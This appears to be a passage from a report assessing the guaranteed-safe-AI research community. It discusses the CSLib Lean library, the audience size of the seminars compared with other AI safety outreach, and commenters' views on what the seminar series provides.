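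CSLib could even help with simple world models. It already defines a labelled transition system, which is a set of states with rules for which state can follow another after a given action. The tank fits this definition, since opening the valve at 9.3 bar can lead to any pressure from 9.3 to 9.8. But this basic definition doesn't include probabilities, and somebody would still have to find out how a real tank behaves.

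Two of the eight people who wrote the CSLib paper have links to guaranteed safe AI. Clark Barrett co-wrote the position paper, presented at the summit and gave a seminar. Alexandre Rademaker works at Atlas Computing, which Miyazono runs. The other six come from Amazon, Google DeepMind, universities and the organisation that develops Lean, which all had their own reasons to want such a library.

Of the three projects, CSLib has the weakest documented connection to the organised activities, although it may have the greatest effect. It was only a few months old in February 2026, so it started after the summit. Barrett and Miyazono could have discussed the idea there, but there is no public record that they did. Barrett and colleagues don't mention the summit or the seminars, and they don't cite the position paper that Barrett helped to write. The invitation to Barrett's seminar in November 2025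 doesn't mention CSLib either, and Lummis listed two other papers as reading for it.

The library is also better prepared than the seminars or the newsletter for an organiser to leave. A steering committee of six raises money and sets the overall direction. Five maintainers look after the code and plan to invite new maintainers based on their contributions. *Computer Science as Infrastructure* (2026) describes the first definitions and automatic tools that contributors share. By May 2026 the library also had a benchmark built on it, *CSLibPremiseBench* (2026), which tests how well software can find the existing theorems that a new proof needs. Finding them becomes more important as a library grows.

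### How small is small?

The activities around guaranteed safe AI are much smaller than the best-known ones in AI safety. For example, the Center for AI Safety's AI Safety Newsletter has about 80 times as many subscribers as the seminars had at the end of 2025. A general newsletter is open to anyone who wants to keep up with AI, including journalists, students and civil servants, while far fewer people have the knowledge of both logic and machine learning needed to follow a talk on verifying neural networks.

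A fairer comparison is with the AI safety events newsletter that Horizon Omega, the same small organisation, used to run. It had about three and a half times as many subscribers as the seminars, which is unsurprising because it covered the whole of AI safety.

*The AI × Biosecurity Research Hackathon* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Raldúa Veuthey et al., 2026) reports that Apart Research's January 2026 hackathon on AI manipulation drew over 500 participants and 70 projects from 26 countries, or about seven people per project. At that ratio, the nine known projects from the Secure Program Synthesis Hackathon would suggest about 60 participants. This is a rough guess, because there may have been more projects and the teams may have been smaller.

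The January event was also easier to join. Someone can study chatbot manipulation by writing prompts and reading the answers, but many projects on verified software require knowing a language such as Dafny or Lean. The best teams in January could also present posters at a workshop in Paris the following month.

Specialists would learn more from the share of qualified people who took part, but nobody has counted how many qualified people there are. The academic meetings give some idea, since even the NSF workshop in Philadelphia drew only about 80 people. The seminars' live audience is small but respectable by comparison. It could be enough for useful research if the same people kept coming back, but the published figures don't show whether they did.

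### What people said they gained

Three people commented on the 2026 funding proposal for the Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars. Mehta valued Lummis's choice of speakers and said that work on guaranteed safe AI was still at an early stage and that talks were very important for helping it grow. He was already convinced of the approach when he recommended the seminars, since he thought that if humanity does better than muddling through the arrival of advanced AI, guaranteed safe AI will probably be the reason.

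The commenter who had moved into AI safety from another field said that presenting at a seminar has the more practical benefit of making such scientists more visible. This benefit goes to speakers, not to people who watch a recording, and the series had only 19 speakers in its 18 known talks.

Pip Foweraker praised the quality of the earlier talks and considered the budget reasonable, but didn't mention gaining anything personally.

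These three supported a funding appeal, so they are not a neutral sample. Their comments are most useful for identifying kinds of benefit, and they named a good choice of topics, new contacts and visibility. None mentioned a paper, a job or a collaboration that began at a seminar.
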